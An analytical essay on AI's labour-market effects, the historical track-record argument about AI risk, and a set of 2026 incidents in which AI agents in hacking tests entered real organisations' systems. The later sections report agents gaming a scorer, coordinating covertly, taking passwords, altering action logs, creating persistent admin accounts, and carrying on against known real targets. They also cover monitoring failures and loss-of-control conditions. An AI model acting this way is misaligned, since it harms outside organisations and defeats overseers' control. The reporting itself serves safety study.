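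In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and examines what happens as that power grows. He separates work that the economy needs in order to grow, such as producing energy or making discoveries, from work it could grow without, such as live performance. In his model, computers eventually take over all of the first kind, while people may keep some of the second. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to replace the workers, which corresponds to the robot's rent in the example.

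Wages need not fall in Restrepo's model, but the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, shrinks towards zero. Suppose it would take H units of computing power to reproduce all human work, and the economy has Q units. In a simplified version of his result,

labour share = H / (H + Q).

If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 99 times H, their share falls to 1 per cent, even if each worker is paid as much as before. The rest goes to the computers' owners.

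In Korinek and Suh's model, rising wages therefore depend on machines never automating every human task, while Restrepo assumes that they can. In Restrepo's model, workers can still earn a decent living if computing power stays valuable enough. Neither model predicts that people must become poor, because everyone could own machines. But both imply that if AI can do all work cheaply, most people's living standards will depend much more on ownership and taxes than on their jobs.

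### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest sign of substitution is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records covering millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations were not losing their jobs. The falls were concentrated where people used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them learn or check their work.

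The fall may have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law made it more expensive to employ software developers. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, which rules out causes that affected all of a firm's workers equally, but not those that led firms to cut junior programmers in particular.

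Broader studies of workers have found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It ruled out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 1 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (The Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT.

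These findings don't rule out job losses among young workers. If 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs were 2 per cent of the workforce, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would remove about a quarter of 1 per cent of all jobs, too few to stand out in national figures. All three studies also use data from 2025 or earlier, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

More recently, Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, much as the telephone operators had.

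The AI assistant that made support workers about 15 per cent more productive shows how a complement can reduce employment. If customers ask for the same amount of help, the company needs only 1/1.15, or 87 per cent, as many workers. It would keep all of them only if demand rose by 15 per cent, and people rarely call a helpline more often because it has become efficient. A chatbot that resolves the whole problem is closer to the mechanical switch. The decline is not universal, since the Philippine industry association told The Straits Times that its member companies had added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Companies may be moving work there from more expensive countries while they automate. If so, employment in the Philippines could keep rising for some time before it falls.

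The American labour share has also fallen. According to the International Business Times (December 2026), employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. Restrepo's model predicts a fall like this, but AI is only one possible cause. The share had been declining since about 2000, long before language models, and economists have blamed competition from China, the growing power of a few large companies, and earlier kinds of automation.

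AI could also be lowering workers' share of income without replacing anyone. Chipmakers are earning enormous profits from building data centres, and those profits don't go to workers. Gross income also includes an allowance for equipment wearing out, which grows when businesses buy expensive computers that last only a few years. If AI were already doing a large part of the country's work, output per hour should be rising unusually fast, but it is growing by only about 2 per cent a year.

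## Whether a good record tells us anything about AI

In about eighty years, computers have helped physicists build hydrogen bombs, given false warnings of nuclear attack and caused a half-hour crash in share prices, but they have not ended civilisation. The track-record argument is that AI will not end it either, because earlier technologies did not.

### Warnings that turned out wrong

The investor Marc Andreessen made the argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He traced the fear of new technology to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. Fire can burn down a city, he wrote, but it also kept people warm and made civilisation possible. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same argument in a public debate that year. He said that Socrates opposed writing, the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and some people thought passengers on fast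 trains would be unable to breathe.

Both men chose examples in which the worriers were wrong. But people who thought airships too dangerous for mass transport were right, as were those who suspected certain pesticides and food additives of causing disease. Leaving out such cases is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. Here the filter is whether a technology turned out to be safe, which is what is in doubt about AI. Some technologies also became safe because people acted on the warnings. Steamboats, mines and early aircraft killed many people before governments regulated them.

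Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had said that AI is unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun replied that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier. Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion is an example. But Good was writing about a machine that could design better machines, and no such machine existed then, so decades of computers that couldn't do this don't test his prediction.

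### AI as an ordinary powerful technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a much more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal because they see it as a tool that will transform society over decades, and think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They use the word for electricity and the internet too, so it doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor.

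Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages in their argument about speed. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through the economy, no faster than people change their habits and organisations change their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as who will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistics, partly because complicated models fail in ways that tests miss. One hospital program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its clues. It did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of real cases.

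They reject the idea that a person should approve everything an AI system does, because that person soon starts approving things without checking them. They prefer audits, live monitoring, strict limits on what a program can reach, and automatic brakes like those regulators introduced after the flash crash. They also expect organisations to try AI on small jobs first. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would then switch it off and redesign it, long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory.

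This argument is convincing for a robot that steals on its first errand, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing to absorb harm and recover from it. The main alternative is nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI. The essay argues that nonproliferation would be nearly impossible to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few models with the same flaws, much as CrowdStrike's customers depended on the same file. It acknowledges that making AI widely available helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to contain. The essay also leaves out military AI, so it offers no reassurance about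 missile warnings.

### The replies, and a narrower claim

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes several of the essay's claims. It argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis program, but a doctor can start using ChatGPT immediately, and one survey found that 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. The adopters who matter most in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armies, and an AI company needs nobody's permission to use its own models for research.

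The group also doubts that ordinary security would control a very capable AI. Firms that defend against fraudsters can assume that their own spam filters won't work against them, but spy agencies can't assume that their staff are loyal, so they check loyalty as well as passwords. If AI systems become as capable as a hostile intelligence service, developers will need to know whether their own systems are working against them.

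Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that the group was confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. Another survey found that only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. They also did not think that self-improving AI would settle the matter, because many limits on its power lie outside the software. An AI that is better at designing drugs still has to wait for clinical trials. In a footnote, though, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

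Later work gives that possibility more attention. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still expects AI to amplify people's abilities more than it replaces them. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its work will include testing how close AI is to automating AI research. They still believe in bottlenecks, but their claim now depends on something measurable.

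Slow adoption also does not protect people from every risk. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan separate their case about jobs from their case about safety, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. By the same logic, an AI agent that acts without permission does not have to wait either. Their case for safety therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up.

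### How the predictions have fared

The prediction of slow economic change has held up so far. Output per hour is growing at an ordinary rate, and the clearest job losses are limited to particular groups and occupations. But the AI Futures Project expected self-improvement to begin between 2027 and 2035, so both sides would have predicted fairly ordinary figures for 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained forecasters on events such as elections. Chess rewards fast calculation, but they thought world events involve so much chance that trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to lie at the human level, since every earlier champion had also looked unbeatable until someone better came along.

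AI has quickly caught up with human forecasters. According to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026), AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Rough estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* put the best AI at 30 points and professional forecasters at 35, on a scale where random guessing scores −20. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. Their lead was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

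A tie doesn't show whether people are already near the limit. If they are, AI should draw level and stay there, but if not, it should pull clearly ahead in the next few tournaments.

The other prediction was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that giving to charity is a poor test, because people often do it willingly. The prediction as worded therefore still stands, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

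Evidence on whether AI can improve itself is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's agents completed, without help, about 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Both results can be true, since a good assistant may be unable to run a project, but the agents' completion rate had doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March.

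In computer security, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems first. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November. Attackers exploited about 1.4 per cent of them, the same share as before, so the number exploited has roughly doubled. Finding flaws first is also of little use to defenders who have no time to repair them, and repairs are slow. According to Infosecurity Magazine (November 2026), a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

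### Agriculture and industry hurt people first

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI turns out to be a normal technology, most people who live through the change could be worse off. Farming fed far larger populations, but according to the essay, farmers had worse health and shorter lives for about ten thousand years. Factories made goods cheaper, but disease and pollution spread through the towns around them. Deaths rose in the mid-nineteenth century, especially among children, until sewers and public health laws began to help. Later generations gained enormously from both changes, but these gains came too late for the people who died early.

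The author gathered the essay's wider evidence rather loosely, by asking ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations in history and then whether each had plausibly harmed most of the people it first affected. The author admits that this was a leading question. There are also clear exceptions, such as vaccines, sanitation and refrigeration, which helped people almost immediately. The essay's explanation is that inventions which meet a need directly do good straight away, while those that reorganise production tend to benefit the powerful first.

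Readers pointed out that large cities had been deadly since Roman times, that child labour was older than factories, and that electricity and telephones spread with much less suffering. The pattern is therefore strongest for farming and weaker for everything since. But AI does reorganise production, and the essay gives two-to-one odds that, even if the world has reached a good future with superintelligence by 2040, people will widely agree that AI did more harm than good for a time.

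An excellent long-run record can include a century of misery. The harm to those farmers and factory workers lasted for generations, but their descendants recovered, which could not happen after extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment.

### What eighty years without a catastrophe can show

No computer has ended civilisation since the 1940s. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a formula for learning from this kind of record, now known as the rule of succession:

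chance of the event next time = (times it has happened + 1) / (times it could have happened + 2).

Laplace first treated every possible value of the unknown chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. Each year without a catastrophe then makes the high values less probable. After 80 such years, the rule puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at (0 + 1) / (80 + 2) = 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the next *m* years is *m* / (81 + *m*), or 11 per cent for ten years and almost 50 per cent for eighty.

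The figure of 1.2 per cent is not a good estimate of the danger. Before the first computer ran, the same rule would have given an absurdly high 50 per cent chance of catastrophe in the first year, and starting from a more sensible figure produces a lower estimate today. The calculation does show how little 80 years can rule out. A simpler check needs no starting assumption. If the true risk were *r* a year, the chance of getting through 80 years safely would be (1 − *r*)^80. For a risk of 10 per cent a year, that is about 1 in 4,600, so we can reject a risk that high. For a risk of 1 per cent a year, it is 45 per cent, so the record can't rule that risk out.

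A defender of the track-record argument might reply that we should count every technology, not only computers. The result then depends on what counts as one technology. The five transformations in the table are those listed in the LessWrong essay, and the last two totals are invented.

| What counts as one trial | Trials without a catastrophe | Chance for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| A year of computing | 80 | 1.2 per cent |
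| A great transformation, such as farming or writing | 5 | 14 per cent |
| A major technology | 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| Any invention | 10,000,000 | 0.00001 per cent |

The record is very reassuring if AI is one more invention, like a new kind of zip, but if it belongs with farming, we can learn almost nothing from only five examples. We can't use the formula to decide which description is right.

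It also requires that the chance be the same in every trial. Eighty years of carrying cars safely is little evidence that a bridge can carry a train. For most of the past eighty years, computers did not choose their own next step, people did essential work that computers couldn't, and someone could usually stop a machine or repair the damage. If AI removes those conditions, neither 1.2 per cent nor 0.1 per cent applies, and the correct figure could be higher or lower.

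The AI Futures Project compares this with early 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people judged the danger by how rarely terrible pandemics happen, while others projected forward from how fast this virus was spreading. The second group was right, but one example proves little, and the AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Its more useful point is that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none.

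Narayanan and Kapoor use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread, but they argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that catastrophic AI risk has no useful reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. They use this argument to dismiss numerical estimates of AI catastrophe. It is an equally strong objection to treating eighty safe years of computing as reassurance about AI.

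### Disasters that leave no historians

The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a computer had killed everyone in 1983, nobody would be alive to record it. Anyone who checks whether humanity has gone extinct will therefore find that it has not, however dangerous the past was.

Suppose computers have a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone within eighty years on each of 1,000 planets, and a 0.1 per cent chance on each of another 1,000. About 100 planets in the first group survive, and about 999 in the second. Historians on all of the surviving planets can correctly write that computers have never wiped them out, but they can't determine from that fact alone which group their planet is in.

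Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that it makes people underestimate the risk of extinction. Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. Someone might agree with Thomas because 91 per cent of the 1,099 surviving planets belong to the safer group, so a historian who could be on any of them has good reason to think that hers was probably safe. But this assumes that there were equal numbers of safe and dangerous planets at the start, and we have only one planet from which to judge that.

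The problem applies only to extinction, because people would survive an irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment and some would probably be able to recognise it. The absence of those outcomes is therefore ordinary evidence, though it covers only eighty years. People also survive near misses, so false alarms like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983 can be better evidence about the danger than the absence of nuclear war since 1945.

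### Drawing inventions from an urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are inventions that do good, and grey balls are inventions that do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one. They cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things.

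His main example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Before 1930 or so, nobody knew that this was impossible. Real bombs require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, though not because of anyone's good judgement. If bombs had been as easy to make as in his example, a few murderous people would have been enough to destroy most cities.

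If one ball in every 1,000 is black, the chance of drawing 1,000 balls without finding a black one is 0.999^1,000, or 37 per cent. A long run of harmless inventions is therefore weak evidence that the urn contains no black balls. AI could also speed up invention. Some heads of AI companies expect it to compress a century of progress into a few years. If people made a hundred years' worth of inventions in ten years, the risk per year would rise about tenfold, even if no single invention were more dangerous than before.

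Critics object that inventions, unlike balls, can make one another less dangerous. Better vaccines, for example, make an engineered virus less deadly. People can also choose what to invent first, and Bostrom himself recommends developing protective technologies early. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell (2024) argue that faster growth can reduce the total risk, because richer societies spend more on safety and pass through dangerous periods sooner. Growth has this effect only if societies do spend more on safety and the dangerous invention leaves them time to do so.

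Bostrom's possible remedies have attracted more hostility. He considers much stronger world government and constant surveillance of everybody, so that the police could stop anyone about to use a black ball. Such a system might end in permanent tyranny. Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint about restricting AI also applies to it: dangerous new technologies will keep arriving, so governments would keep acquiring powers and rarely give them up.

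The home-made bomb also involves deliberate misuse, so it would not cause an uncontrolled ending. An AI agent that did harm without being told to could in principle be a black ball that led to one.

### Whether "AI is different" is an excuse

Many sceptics are tired of hearing that AI is different. When they say that people have always managed to control their tools, someone answers that superintelligence will be cleverer than its controllers. When they point to a shortage of computer chips, they are told that it will find a way around the shortage, and when they say that today's systems don't behave like this, they are told that future ones will. Any comparison with past technology can be dismissed by appealing to an imaginary future machine, and no observation of a real one counts as evidence against it. Predictions from pure reasoning also have a poor record. Economists still disagree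 even about how much the internet has already added to output.

This is a fair complaint against anyone who won't say how AI differs from earlier technologies, but people can name differences and check them. No one had a reason to think that electric lighting would learn to do office work, whereas there is an obvious way to teach AI to do it. As *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) points out, developers can pay people to record themselves doing a task and train the next model on the recordings. Its pseudonymous writer thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability.

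That question matters a great deal for jobs, but its answer doesn't settle whether people would stay in control. An AI system that could do every job might still stop when its owner told it to, while a much narrower one, good only at breaking into computers, might not. The slow pace of change from AI so far doesn't settle whether people would stay in control either. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first.

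The useful differences between AI and earlier computers are therefore the ones that would remove whatever made earlier failures recoverable, and each can be tested. If AI agents keep writing research papers that experts reject, a sudden burst of self-improvement becomes less plausible. If experts start to accept the papers, Narayanan and Kapoor have said that would affect their confidence. Hospitals, banks and power companies can test whether they could operate with their AI systems switched off. Developers can test whether an agent stays within the limits they set, and in 2026 some agents did not.

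## The AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. In September, an OpenAI model in training reached the internet although the company had tried to block its access.

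Before releasing a model, AI companies test whether it can hack so they know what to guard against. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run programs without affecting anything outside. They also switch off some safeguards, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. This leaves the sandbox as the main protection against harm.

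### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI (2026) reports that it had turned off the filters that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking, and that the models it tested were less likely to refuse. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part.

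Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone. About 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198 unsolved tasks.

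The research organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part, but more than half of those that used the board did.

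The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's program made no such check, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Several agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then told it to proceed, with a six-minute deadline. A model's account of why it acts can be wrong, but here the written reasoning at least shows that the agents had mentioned the limit before they crossed it.

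Hugging Face was the first to notice an attack, when its own AI-based monitoring raised the alarm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that AI agents carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model they used. When staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to an open model on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. The agents had taken passwords and some private data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets. It repaired the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the passwords.

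OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and concerned agents that had gained control of part of its own research network. The next day, the company linked the agents to Hugging Face and shut the tests down. According to its technical report, staff had reported by 23 July that all work with that family of models had stopped, but they found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later the agents' activity crashed the shared software store. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents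 had a new board by the next day.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, about one in 23,500, in which Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. This rate is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it reaches a real target, because most of the runs may never have reached one.

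The models' task was again to find a flag, this time on a fictional company's network. Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it uses for the public, but with their safety training. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left them connected to the internet.

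The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful program to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
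- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test, and stopped.

The software library's own security system removed the harmful program. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs. It was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the research model and for the early part of every run, because the company had given its models false information. It is a poor description of Opus 4.7, which continued after it had recognised a real company. Anthropic also notes that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

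The news site The Information reported Meta's case in early August, and Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Irregular had again left the internet open during a hacking test, and the model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, used a security flaw to enter another company's service. According to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Star, the model reportedly altered that company's internal systems. Irregular said this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta said it was investigating. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta authorised weaker safeguards during tests and how it watched for unusual behaviour.

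Google confirmed in the autumn that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran in May. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Gemini stopped each time it determined that the company was real. A model that is able to break in can evidently also stop by itself, at least some of the time.

### The shutdown that failed in September

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and introduced new rules. Fortune (2026) reported that the rules required monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and gave staff another 30 minutes to confirm it was a false alarm or stop the run.

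On 20 September, OpenAI was training a research model on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot service. Nobody had switched off a safeguard for this task. OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did.

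In September, the automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the model ran for another two and a half hours. Under the August rules, staff should have stopped it within half an hour of the alert, so it ran about two hours too long. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days to raise the alarm that led it to stop the agents, but had then stopped the tests quickly.

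OpenAI ended that training run and then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until 1 October. A faster way to halt the model would have shortened the September breach, but only if someone had given the order. On 27 June the people on call had advised against stopping the run.

### Three conditions for losing control

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues published in February 2026, gives three conditions for a loss of control. An AI system must be capable enough to undermine human control. It must tend to use its abilities that way. And people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical its work is, what it can access and what it can do without asking for approval.

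A loss of control requires all three conditions at once. An AI that was very good at hacking but not inclined to resist its owners would not cause one, and neither would an AI that resisted its owners but had no access to anything important. The incidents compare with the conditions as follows.

| Incident | Capability | Propensity | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | High: hundreds of agents cooperated and entered well-defended systems | Partial: they exceeded their task and tried to deceive the scoring program | Wide access and few safeguards, but no critical work |
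| Anthropic, April to July | Modest: the models used basic methods | Mixed: one carried on knowingly, one persuaded itself that the targets were simulated, one stopped | Internet open by mistake, no critical work |
| Meta, August | Modest: the model used a flaw in one service | Not established | Internet open by mistake, no critical work |
| OpenAI, September | Moderate: the model found a gap in a filter | Partial: it got around a restriction | Restricted access, but the shutdown failed |

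*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) summarises the report's February judgement that AI systems showed early signs of some of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. That judgement needs qualifying after July, because the agents found previously unknown weaknesses, divided up the work and got through the defences of two technology companies. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

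The evidence on what the agents were inclined to do is more ambiguous. They looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. They were trying to fool the automatic scoring, though, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Neither company's account describes a model that set out to escape its owners. However, some of OpenAI's agents drifted from their tasks and began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. An agent can behave like that without wanting power for itself, which matters for the argument that AI systems' goals could bring them into conflict with people.

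The environment placed few restrictions on the agents, but no hospital or power grid depended on them, so OpenAI could switch them off without hurting anyone. The decision would have been much harder if the same model had been running a payment system.

### Whether the agents could have kept going

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called the Hugging Face intrusion a "textbook case" of loss of control, meaning that an AI system had acted in ways its developers did not intend. None of these incidents meets the stricter definition, under which regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI regained control within days of noticing, and the damage to Hugging Face was repairable.

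None of these agents kept running after people tried to stop it. To do that, an agent would need computers that its owners could not switch off, and probably a copy of its model, a very large file that it would have to steal and run somewhere. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out. The July agents got into many machines, but shutting down OpenAI's own runs was enough to end their activity.

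A few episodes came closer to persistence. In June, OpenAI agents were leaving notes on a German wiki when its administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order. One agent made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" so that it would last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and that remained after their run was stopped. They used it to regain administrator access, and OpenAI's staff had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

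In each case, the later agents were running because OpenAI had started them. If the company had stopped launching new runs, the notes and accounts would have been useless, unless someone else's agents had found them.

### How good the evidence is

The most systematic review of the evidence so far does not cover these incidents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 for evidence of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as deceiving people strategically, cheating for a reward and copying oneself. The review assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

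Their October review concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. Most of the studies found worrying behaviour, but in artificial settings, and none did well on whether its results would carry over to the real world. The evidence on self-copying was split, with one study on each side. The researchers also note that striking results attract more attention, so their selection probably included too many.

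The review is a good reason not to treat laboratory demonstrations as proof, but a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The Hugging Face intrusion supplies some of what the 19 studies lacked, because the companies, passwords and damage were real. It is especially good evidence of cheating for a reward, but adds almost nothing on self-copying. It also lacks the main strength of an experiment, since nobody varied one thing at a time. OpenAI tried something like this afterwards and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level when they were given the instructions and software from its public coding product. The company calls this result preliminary. If it holds up, ordinary safeguards greatly reduce that tendency, except in tests that remove them.

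The review also judged it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, an accurate understanding of what they are and where they are running. A system would need such awareness to plot against its owners, but an agent with internet access can also be dangerous when its awareness is poor. Mythos 5 did harm because it was wrong about where it was running.

The researchers doubt that anyone can responsibly run a realistic experiment on the most dangerous behaviours, because a test of whether an AI system can escape permanently would be unsafe if the system did escape. Evidence about such behaviours will probably keep coming from accidents.

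### Amodei's warning and the dispute over who defines the danger

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He said the industry should slow down. His forecast covers March to September 2027, so it cannot be judged yet. The July intrusion explains why he imagined a swarm, but it involved only 700 agents inside two companies for a few days. To take over the internet, agents would have to hold much of it while every security team tried to remove them. For agents to be able to do that within a year, models would have to keep improving very quickly, perhaps by speeding up AI research themselves.

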